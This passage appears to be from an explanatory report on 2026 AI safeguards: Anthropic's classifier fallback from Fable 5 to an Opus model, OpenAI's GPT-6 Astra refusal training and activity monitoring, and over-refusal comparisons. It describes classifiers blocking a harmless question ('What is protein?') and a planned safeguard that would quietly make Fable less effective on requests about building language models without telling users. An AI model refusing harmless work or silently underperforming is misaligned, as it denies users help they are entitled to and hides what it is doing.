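In mid-2026, when classifiers blocked a request to Fable 5, the Claude app reran it on an Opus model and told the user about the switch, according to Anthropic's help page. Developers could set up the same fallback. The user often got an answer instead of a refusal, but it was sampled from the other model's distribution rather than Fable's target distribution. The classifiers also checked files and search results that the model read, and they blocked some requests outright.

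The switch could happen unnecessarily. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered it, though the same question later got a normal answer. Anthropic said it was working to reduce such false positives.

OpenAI's published account of GPT-6 Astra emphasises training and monitoring. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

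Users can see a refusal or a change of model, but a steered response can look like any other. Anthropic first planned to include a less visible safeguard in Fable 5. According to the original system card (the safety report published with the model), quoted by Simon Willison (2026), Fable would be less effective on requests about building advanced language models, and users would not be told or switched to another model. Anthropic later revised the card to say that this safeguard no longer differed in nature from the others.
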